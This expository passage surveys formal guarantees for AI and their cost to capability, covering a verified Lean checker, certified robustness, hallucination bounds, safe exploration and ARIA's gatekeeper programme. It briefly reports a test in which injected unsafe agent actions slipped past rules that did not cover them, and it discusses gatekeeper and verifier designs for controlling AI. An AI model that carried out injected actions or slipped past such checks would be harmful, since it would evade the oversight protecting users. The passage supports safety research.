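One impressive recent example of a verified program is a proof checker called con-leche. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent after the summer's bugs, under close supervision from Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a false theorem if that set theory is consistent. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on the whole of Mathlib, and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

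The proof didn't slow con-leche down, though it isn't why con-leche is fast. A guarantee can slow a checker down when it has to be produced again on every run, as in Breitner's earlier attempt, which justified each step separately in set theory. That checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, partly because of this extra work, which Breitner calls a "certification tax". Con-leche avoids that work because its proof was done once, before anyone runs the checker.

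con-leche's guarantee still depends on the official kernel, which checked the proof, and on the compiler, whose bugs could make the running program differ from the one Claude reasoned about. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

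In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that had machine-checked proofs and kept data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code interacted with unverified code, the operating system or the network. For instance, a proof may assume that each message arrives at most once, but a real network may deliver it twice. The study supports verification, since the proofs apparently did eliminate the errors they covered, but "verified" is a poor description of a whole system when only its core has been verified.

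Lean's kernel guarantees that a theorem is true, which is an output-level guarantee, but not that the file is safe to open. Compiling a Lean file can run code in it, so Buzzard put the Fermat proof in a sandbox before compiling it, in case it deleted files. For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof.

### How much work has a checkable specification

Some tasks have a short complete specification. A sorting program, for example, must return the same items it was given, each as many times as before, in increasing order. If the specification required only increasing order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification. Compilers and distributed databases need much longer specifications, but people can write them. In all these cases, the specification is useful because it is easier to get right than the program.

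Nobody has a specification of a good summary of a supplier's document. Koomullil (2026) makes a useful distinction in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*. One can prove that an output satisfies a stated rule, given the inputs, but proving that a diagnosis is correct would require a formal description of the world, which Koomullil doesn't attempt. The framework uses Lean to check the structured steps around a language model, such as whether an agent's action meets its stated preconditions. It is not meant for creative writing or open-ended generation.

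In a small test with an agent in a file system, Koomullil's Lean-checked rules blocked 67 percent of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28 percent for a simple list of forbidden patterns. The Lean-checked rules blocked no harmless destructive actions, such as deletions that the task called for. The other third of the unsafe actions got through because the rules didn't cover them. Someone could use the log to find and add the missing clauses, but only after those actions had gone through.

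Much of mathematics also lacks a specification. The kernel can't determine which theorems are worth proving or whether a definition will be useful to others. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but warn that a hasty attempt to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. A kernel would accept every line of a badly organised library. Buzzard's Fermat project continues partly to deliver a promised document in which people can explore the modern proof, and Lean can't check whether such a document explains the proof well.

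The model that searches for proofs can still be general. It can also explain the proofs, choose the next problem and answer email, but the kernel's guarantee covers only the proofs.

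## Guarantees of robustness and truth

Lean's kernel can check a proof from its text alone, without information about the model that wrote it. Some other guarantees can't be checked from the output alone. *Certified robustness* is a proof that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gives the same answer after any small change to the input. The answer "cat" isn't enough to show this, because the guarantee also covers images that nobody has submitted. A guarantee never to state a falsehood can't be checked this way either, because "the shop opens at nine" is the same sentence whether or not it is true.

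Researchers have measured or proved a loss of capability from guarantees of both robustness and truth. These losses are therefore the best evidence for the view that guarantees and general capability conflict.

### Small changes to an image

CIFAR-10 is a standard test made up of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary network classifies 99.5 percent of the test images correctly. But an attacker can usually make an ordinary network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice.

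If each colour value may change by up to 2 steps in either direction, an image with 3,072 colour values has up to 5^3072 variants, or about 10^2147. An outside checker can't run the network on all of them, so it has to analyse the network's arithmetic. Doing this exactly is NP-hard, and the known exact methods can take exponential time.

Robustness alone is easy to guarantee. A classifier that always answers "cat" is perfectly robust, but it is correct only about 10 percent of the time. Researchers therefore report two figures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change to the image alters the answer.

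### Bound propagation

The simplest way to get such a proof is to carry intervals through the network:

1. Replace each input value with the interval of values it may take.
2. Compute the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could have, given those intervals.
3. Repeat this for every layer, up to the final scores.
4. Certify the answer if its lowest possible lead over every other class is positive.

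Suppose a network has two inputs, x = 0.5 and y = 0.4, and each may change by up to 0.1. Its first layer computes a = x + y and b = max(0, x − y), and the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by a − 2b − 0.2. The interval for a is 0.7 to 1.1, and the interval for b is 0 to 0.3. These intervals guarantee only that the difference in scores is at least 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, the method can't certify the answer "cat".

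Yet the true minimum lead is 0.1, so the answer is robust. The interval method failed to show this because it combined the lowest a, which requires x = 0.4, with the highest b, which requires x = 0.6. These errors grow from layer to layer, and for ordinary networks the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything.

*Certified training* addresses this by penalising a network whose intervals are too wide to certify the right answers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines this penalty with a second one for mistakes on attacked images. A slower, more exact verifier then checks the trained network.

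Their experiments give an unusually direct measure of what the proof costs. They first trained a "teacher" network on attacked images, without regard to proofs, and then a certifiable "student" with the same architecture. With changes of up to 8 steps per colour value, the results were as follows (percent correct):

| Network | Unaltered images | Under a strong attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
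| Teacher | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |
| Student | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

The verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images for the teacher, although it had up to 1,000 seconds for each. Making the network provable lowered clean accuracy by 20 points, and the student was also somewhat less robust in practice. However, provability protects against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which has some value because researchers have broken many defences that had withstood every earlier attack.

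### Limiting each layer

Another approach builds robustness into the architecture. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses only layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't increase it either. A small change to the image can therefore cause only a small change in the scores. If one class has a large enough lead, this proves that the prediction is robust, without a search for counterexamples.

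Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values. A distance of 36 steps could be a change of 36 steps in one value or of 6 steps in each of 36 values.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* works with any classifier, however large, and treats it as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the procedure:

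1. Make thousands of copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and answer with the class that it chooses most often.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that the classifier chooses this class for a noisy copy.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer for all changes up to a distance of

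R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the image by a distance δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. For any classifier, the probability of the leading class after the move is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ). The probability equals this bound when the classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. As long as the bound is above one half, the leading class remains the most probable. With σ = 64 steps and p = 0.9, for example, R is 64 × 1.28, or about 82 steps.

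This guarantee is statistical, because p is estimated from a sample. In the experiments in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), each certificate had at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. Certification also takes a lot of computation. The standard method took 14 seconds to certify one image on a powerful graphics card, using 10,000 noisy copies.

Accuracy falls because the classifier has to recognise noisy pictures. A larger radius needs more noise because, even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, p is about 0.9993, which limits R to 3.2σ. In Sun and colleagues' results for an existing classifier, noise of 64 steps gave 86.6 percent accuracy on unaltered images but certified nothing at a distance of 255. Noise of 255 steps certified 19.3 percent at that distance, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 48.0 percent. Sun and colleagues propose choosing the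 noise separately for each image, which reduces this tradeoff but does not remove it.

### How much accuracy the certificates cost

The table compares recent results on CIFAR-10. The last row comes from HyCAS, a noise-based method in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026).

| Method | Permitted change, in steps | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
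|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary network | – | 99.5 | – |
| Bound propagation (Melis and colleagues) | 2 in each value | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| Bound propagation (Melis and colleagues) | 8 in each value | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| Limited layers (Hu and colleagues) | distance 36 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| Limited layers (Hu and colleagues) | distance 108 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| Smoothing, noise of 64 (Sun and colleagues) | distance 128 | 86.6 | 57.0 |
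| Smoothing (HyCAS) | distance 191 | 85.4 | 44.3 |

Some of the rows can be compared even though they allow different changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 1.9 steps gives a distance of about 105, so Hu and colleagues' certificates at distance 108 cover nearly the same changes as the first row for bound propagation. Their network certifies fewer images but is 13 points more accurate on unaltered ones. It is also far larger, with 512 million parameters, and was trained on extra synthetic images.

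Part of the gap to 99.5 percent comes from the better architecture of the best ordinary network, not from certificates. Bunzel compared 96 networks that were trained to resist changes of 8 steps, but not proven to, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The resistant networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate.

The loss is greater on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Hu and colleagues' best network for distance 36 reaches 57.0 percent clean and 41.2 percent certified accuracy, while the best ordinary network in Bunzel's data reaches 91.0 percent clean accuracy. That is a loss of 34 points for protection against a barely visible change, and no mechanism in the earlier sections offers so little protection for so large a loss.

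### Whether the loss is inherent

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which robustness and accuracy conflict regardless of the amount of data or computation. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One feature equals the class with probability 0.95. Many weak features each consist of random noise plus a tiny shift towards the class.

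In one example, a classifier can use one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, each shifted by 0.03 toward the right class with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 reverses the shift and makes that classifier wrong 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the attack but is right just 95 percent of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean error rate of e has an accuracy of at most 19e under this attack, so one that is 99 percent accurate on clean data is at most 19 percent accurate under attack.

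This settles the question for their task, but real photographs may be different. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 steps in some colour value. An attack that changes each colour value by at most 8 steps can't make two such images identical. Yang and colleagues prove that if classes are this well separated, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest image.

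The proof assumes that one has every possible image of each class, so it doesn't provide a way to train such a classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of two-class tasks, each of which has a perfectly robust classifier. Ordinary learning reaches 100 percent accuracy on clean inputs, but any learning algorithm averages less than 51 percent under attack, barely better than guessing. The data are enough to learn a fragile rule that works on clean inputs, but not the robust rule.

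For CIFAR-10, the ideal loss V − V(C) is therefore probably close to zero. People classify such pictures accurately and robustly, which supports this conclusion. The measured loss comes from the limits of current training methods and verifiers. It could still last a long time, and the evidence on progress is mixed.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned several bound-propagation methods with the same search procedure. One older method gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over its best published result, so poor tuning caused some of the reported loss. But for changes of 8 steps, they found only marginal improvement since the first methods of this type. They also note that researchers in this field usually tune on the test images, which makes the published figures somewhat too high.

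Larger networks are more promising. In Hu and colleagues' tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 percent and certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. Both accuracies were still rising at the largest size tested.

### Learning to write only valid strings

A guarantee of truth would require a system to write only true statements after learning from a finite number of examples. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) study an idealised version of this problem in *Language Generation in the Limit*. They define a *language* as any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements about chemistry.

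A learner starts with a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one. A teacher shows it strings from the true language one at a time, eventually showing every one. After each string, the learner writes one it has not yet been shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it writes belongs to the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can always succeed, even if the list is countably infinite. This is surprising because for many such lists no learner can work out which language is the true one.

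The result is weaker than a hard guarantee, since nobody knows when the errors have stopped. It also assumes that the true language is on the list and that the teacher never shows an invalid string. Still, it means perfect validity doesn't require complete knowledge. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) explains that the method gives up breadth to achieve validity.

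### Validity bought with powers of ten

Suppose the strings are the positive whole numbers. In one candidate language, every number is valid. For each k, another candidate, Sₖ, contains only the numbers up to k and the powers of ten.

A cautious learner always picks the smallest candidate that contains every number it has read. Because the candidates are nested, this one lies inside the true language, so the learner never makes a mistake. But suppose every number is valid and the learner reads them in order. After reading 1 to 50, it picks S₅₀ and writes 100, 1,000 and so on. After reading up to 5,000, it picks S₅₀₀₀ and writes 10,000. It writes only powers of ten, which make up just seven of the first million numbers, and never writes 51 or 7,343. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm can become narrow in a similar way.

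A learner that tries to cover the whole language risks writing invalid output. If it starts writing arbitrary numbers after reading 1 to 50, the true language might be S₅₀, and nearly everything it writes would be invalid. No finite set of valid examples can rule this out. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2025), Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most lists of candidate languages, a large class of generators, including models that predict one token at a time, can't combine validity with full breadth.

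They also prove that examples of invalid strings remove the conflict. If somebody tells the learner that 51 is invalid, for instance, only the candidates up to S₅₀ remain, and the learner can find the right one as it reads more examples. This is encouraging for AI developers, who routinely train models on people's judgements of bad answers, but the method requires somebody who can recognise invalid answers.

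Partial breadth is possible even without such feedback. Consider a bolder learner that takes a risk each time it reads a new number that isn't a power of ten, by writing the smallest number it has neither read nor written. At all other times it writes a new power of ten. If the true language is Sₖ, it takes at most k risks and so makes at most k mistakes. If every number is valid, it eventually writes about half of them or more. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, prove that some algorithm always achieves this kind of result, in which the output is eventually all valid and covers a share of the language that stays above zero.

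The conflict between validity and breadth returns when a generator must achieve breadth by a deadline. According to *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), it must then output some invalid strings, though these can be rare. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that the trade-off between errors and breadth depends on the list of candidate languages. For every combination of error rate and breadth, there is a list for which that combination is the strictest achievable.

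These results prove a tradeoff between a guarantee and a capability, which few other results in this field do. But they concern infinite languages, unlimited time and the worst possible order of examples, so they don't indicate how much breadth a chatbot would lose.

### Why calibrated models err

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match real frequencies. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often such a model states falsehoods, even if its training text contains none.

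Suppose the training text has 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of these are about people whose birthday appears only once. The standard Good-Turing estimate is that about 200 in 1,000 further such statements would be about people whose birthday the text never gives. About 20 percent of a calibrated model's birthday statements must therefore be about such people. The model cannot work out their birthdays, and a guess is wrong 364 times in 365, so nearly 20 percent of its birthday statements will be false.

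The bound applies to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays or the titles of obscure articles, but not to sums, which a model can work out. Like the cautious learner, a model could avoid the errors by stating only birthdays it has read, but its probabilities would then no longer match real frequencies.

Kalai and Vempala also mention a simpler obstacle to a hard guarantee. Most language models give every string a positive probability, so they will eventually write any given false sentence. Masking can remove invalid JSON by using a grammar to identify it, but no such grammar exists for identifying false sentences.

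### What abstention does

A later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), emphasises that these errors are avoidable for a system that may abstain. A program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never states a falsehood, and it is a sound checker with a safe default. It is also obviously not a general system. (The accurate systems in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem rely on abstention too.)

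Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame the usual way of grading models for part of the problem. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn zero, guessing never hurts. They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p > t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs three points, and a model that is 60 percent sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering. This makes abstention pay, but it gives at best a statistical guarantee, and only if the model's confidence is accurate.

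*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed penalty of this kind in a test of factual knowledge. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 68 percent, and a score of 46. It therefore answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, and abstained or answered only partly on the remaining 10 percent.

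Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, although its accuracy is no higher than 66 percent. It was therefore wrong on at most 12 percent of the questions and gave no full answer to at least 22 percent. It made fewer errors than Fable 5.1 by answering fewer questions, which lowered its accuracy by two or more points. That tradeoff is worthwhile if wrong answers do more harm than missing ones.

A model that attempts little can more easily reach a very low error rate. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate. It gave a wrong answer to only 1 percent of the questions it didn't get right. A model of that size can't store many facts, so it presumably abstained on most of the test.

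Even measuring falsehood takes outside knowledge. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a test may mark a correct answer wrong because its list of accepted answers lacks that wording. A checker that enforced truth while a model was running would need a correct and complete list for every question anyone might ask. Developers can instead require each statement to match a passage in an approved source. If the match must be an exact quotation, a short program can check it against the source, so the match can be a hard guarantee. But this requirement allows only what somebody has already written down, and any mistakes in the source carry over to the output.

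## Guarantees about what happens in the world

Guaranteeing that an output is true requires someone who already knows the facts, and guaranteeing an action's consequences requires knowing what the action will do before anyone takes it. That can be hard to know if nobody has taken the action before.

### The price of never risking ruin

Suppose an agent has 100 days and two actions. Action a earns 1 point a day. Nobody has ever tried action b, and its effect depends on the environment. In an environment called Bonanza, trying b earns 10 points that day and every day afterwards. In an environment called Trap, trying b ends all earnings permanently. The agent can't tell the two environments apart until it tries b.

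An agent that must avoid ruin in both environments can never try b, so it earns 100 points in either. In Trap, nothing could do better. In Bonanza, an agent that tried b on the first day would earn 1,000. Intelligence doesn't help, because the agent makes the same observations in both environments and so has the same probability p of ever trying b. In Bonanza, its expected score is at most

100 × (1 − p) + 1,000 × p = 100 + 900p,

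and p is also its probability of ruin in Trap. Accepting a 1 percent risk of ruin therefore gains it at most 9 points.

Part of the gap between 100 and 1,000 comes from ignorance of the environment, since no agent can count on earning both 1,000 in Bonanza and 100 in Trap. To isolate the effect of the guarantee, let q be the probability that the environment is Trap. An unconstrained agent that tries b at once expects 1,000 × (1 − q) points, so the guarantee lowers the expected score by 900 − 1,000q points if q is below 0.9 and does not lower it if q is higher. At q = 0.5, the loss is 400 points. The guarantee rules out b even if q is one in a million, when the loss is almost 900 points.

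### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) starts from the opposite requirement, that an agent should eventually do as well as possible in any environment. In the paper's setting, every step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of its future rewards. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the gap between its value and the best value still achievable shrinks to zero with probability 1. This requirement is weak in that an agent that has fallen into a trap satisfies it, because no policy would do better from there.

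Even so, an agent that meets the requirement ends up either destroyed or, in Cohen and colleagues' term, incapacitated. They prove that any event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to cause, and this includes the agent's own destruction. An agent that can no longer destroy itself has usually lost many other abilities too.

The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only seven times, although it keeps getting opportunities. Imagine a second environment that is identical up to the eighth attempt and gives the maximum reward forever after it.
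2. The agent never makes the eighth attempt, so it behaves the same way in both environments. In the second one, it passes up the maximum value again and again, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An agent that is must therefore try everything infinitely often.
3. If each attempt at something dangerous destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero. With ε = 0.001, it is about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 attempts.

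The second step assumes that the real environment doesn't itself offer nearly maximal rewards forever.

The theorem applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. It doesn't show that intelligence requires recklessness, because people are intelligent without being optimal in every computable environment. For example, one of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He never tested it, even though he would have missed out if he had been right.

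An agent that weighs probabilities may stop exploring even without a safety rule. In an example from the same paper, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Another action gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 per step from then on, but there is a 50 percent chance that it never gives a reward. If the agent tries this second action immediately, its expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the action still gives nothing at step 100, the agent should be 99 percent sure that it never will, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46, less than the familiar action. A sensible agent without a guarantee would therefore also miss some rewards, so only the additional loss is due to the guarantee.

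### How knowledge removes the dilemma

The dilemma exists only while the agent cannot rule out either environment. If it knows that it is in Bonanza, the guarantee permits b and does not reduce performance. If it knows that it is in Trap, it has no reason to choose b.

The agent may be able to learn which environment it is in without trying b, just as the child could have thrown a doll off the roof first. Suppose the agent can spend one day on an inspection that reveals the environment. It then earns 99 × 10 = 990 points in Bonanza and 99 in Trap, with no risk of ruin in either. The guarantee now lowers its score by at most 10 points.

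A doll isn't a child, though, so this test relies on the assumption that gravity treats the two alike. Any guarantee about an untried action needs some assumption that connects it with past evidence, and an environment model makes these assumptions explicit. (An agent can also leave the exploring to a trusted mentor, which is the solution that Cohen and colleagues propose.)

### World model, specification and verifier

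*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems around such models. The proposed designs share three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

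Suppose an AI proposes a schedule for a country's power stations. The world model gives a range for tomorrow's demand and describes how power lines heat up. The specification sets a maximum temperature for each line. The verifier checks the schedule against every demand level in the range, and the operator uses a backup schedule if the check fails. This design is the wrapper from the section on impossibility theorems, with a checker that can look ahead, as a shield does. The AI can be a black box of any size, so the design doesn't limit how cleverly it searches for schedules.

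The verifier proves a conditional statement, that the lines stay cool *if* the grid behaves as the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what this implies about the real world. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least

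(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, the bound is 99.9 percent for one step but 37 percent for 1,000 steps. A system that acts once a second for a year takes about 32 million steps, so ε must be below about 3 in 10 billion to keep the bound above 99 percent.

The proof does not determine ε, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence. The result is a hard guarantee about the model but at best a statistical guarantee about the world. The estimate may also be too low, because an AI that searches for high-scoring plans will tend to find those where the model is too optimistic. The model may therefore be wrong more often about the AI's plans than about the data used to test it.

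Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Black-box simulators trained on data rank near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to follow from the laws of physics, an ambition of Tegmark and Omohundro, rank higher still. One system can combine several levels, with an exact model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This is sound, but it leads to the same over-blocking as a shield for the office assistant's emails.

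### Whether the models can be good enough

Critics of the proposal argue that engineers have only ever proved things about symbols. Formal verification of a computer on the Perseverance Mars rover, for example, covered its design but not a defective transistor or the Martian atmosphere. The critics also say that nobody can write an adequate model of many of the most important threats. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI for medical research could have a specification limiting how harmful its molecules may be. But predicting what a new virus or molecule does to a human body is far beyond current biology. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simplified bacterium. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even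 perfect physics wouldn't be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

The same problem arises in purely digital settings. A program that sends only ordinary queries could trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To prove that it never will, the verifier would need a model of every system the program might reach.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the charge that the world is too complex. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This is reasonable, but it gives up the hard guarantee, and a model that included all the uncertainty about human biology might lead the verifier to approve very little.

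They also argue that an AI able to endanger humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker only needs to predict the effects of one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might propose. For example, biologists know that smallpox is deadly, but they can't tell from an arbitrary viral genome whether that virus would be.

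Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that these are at least explicit in a world model. This is a strong argument for using world models, but it gives no reason to expect strong guarantees from them.

In 2024, the critics expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help in time with models, specifications and data. The proofs of 2026 don't settle that doubt, because none of them required a model of a human cell. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark demonstrated an automated tool that examined a neural network that had learned to add and wrote a Python program that does the same. A proof then established that the program adds any two numbers correctly. This demonstration doesn't settle the doubt either, because addition has an exact specification and needs no world model.

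People also disagree about how such guarantees would affect capability. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that using verified tools in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Tegmark would remove this disadvantage by law, banning AGI without quantitative safety bounds just as countries ban drugs without them. In some industries, however, a guarantee could increase the amount of useful work AI does by making people willing to use it. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, a project on electricity grids, reports that system operators haven't adopted AI-based methods because these methods lack guarantees.

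### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this design since mid-2024 through a £59 million programme first directed by David Dalrymple. The programme's original goal was to demonstrate AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies each proposed action. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the certificates ARIA wants as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. In an archived call for proposals, ARIA made the programme's success depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain".

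In November 2025, ARIA announced that it was cancelling an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to software for writing models and checking proofs. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

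Its applications have moved from physical systems towards cybersecurity. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight new cybersecurity projects and says ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes. The earlier projects continue. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and started working with industrial partners. ARIA doesn't yet report an AI system that runs a physical process under a proved guarantee.

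ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI progress and the state of politics, and the programme runs until the end of 2027, so the change isn't evidence that the design fails. But the new focus is on problems where most of the environment is software, which is much easier to model than a supply chain. Verification also has a better record with software. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. For applications outside software, Ammann writes of guarantees "relative to a formal model".

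### Bounding the probability of harm

If nobody knows which world model is right, a system can consider several at once. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. They give a veto only to members whose theories are still credible. With a simple vote, the committee could approve a harmful action if the correct member were in the minority. Always following the most pessimistic member would prevent this, but it would let any member block an action, however implausible their theory.

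Their system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data arrive. Let K be the set of credible theories. A theory belongs to K if its current probability is at least α times the total probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max { P(harm | theory i) : i in K }

holds for every action at every point in time, as long as α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

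For example, suppose four theories started with equal probabilities of 25 percent, and the evidence has since changed these as follows:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 0.2% |
| C | 4% | 30% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average prediction is a 2.2 percent chance of harm, so a system that averaged the theories and had a 5 percent risk limit would allow the action. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. With α = 0.012, theory D drops out of K and theory C stays in, so the bound on the risk is 30 percent and the system blocks the action. For 99 percent confidence, α must be below 0.0025. Theory D then stays in K, and the bound rises to 90 percent.

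The method works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. Bengio and colleagues rely on a bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. In the example, if the true theory started at 25 percent, the chance that it ever falls below 1.25 percent is at most 5 percent. While it stays above that level, it remains in K, so the maximum over K is at least as high as the true theory's prediction.

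This statistical guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior probability, though it doesn't require anyone to know which theory is true. Nobody has such a list for a world that includes people. Choosing α also requires some idea of how large the true theory's prior is.

#### The exploding machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times. Each option's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. At the start, the agent considers all 1,024 possible lists equally likely. If any single reward is above a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

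Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the outcome depended strongly on α. With α close to zero, the system blocked almost every option, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The system rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and the agent earned more up to a point but often died. A comparison system that knew the hidden list could prevent nearly all deaths with a strict limit on risk, and it generally earned more than a system that averaged over the theories. Knowing the list therefore let the agent stay safe while giving up less reward, as the inspection did in Bonanza and Trap.

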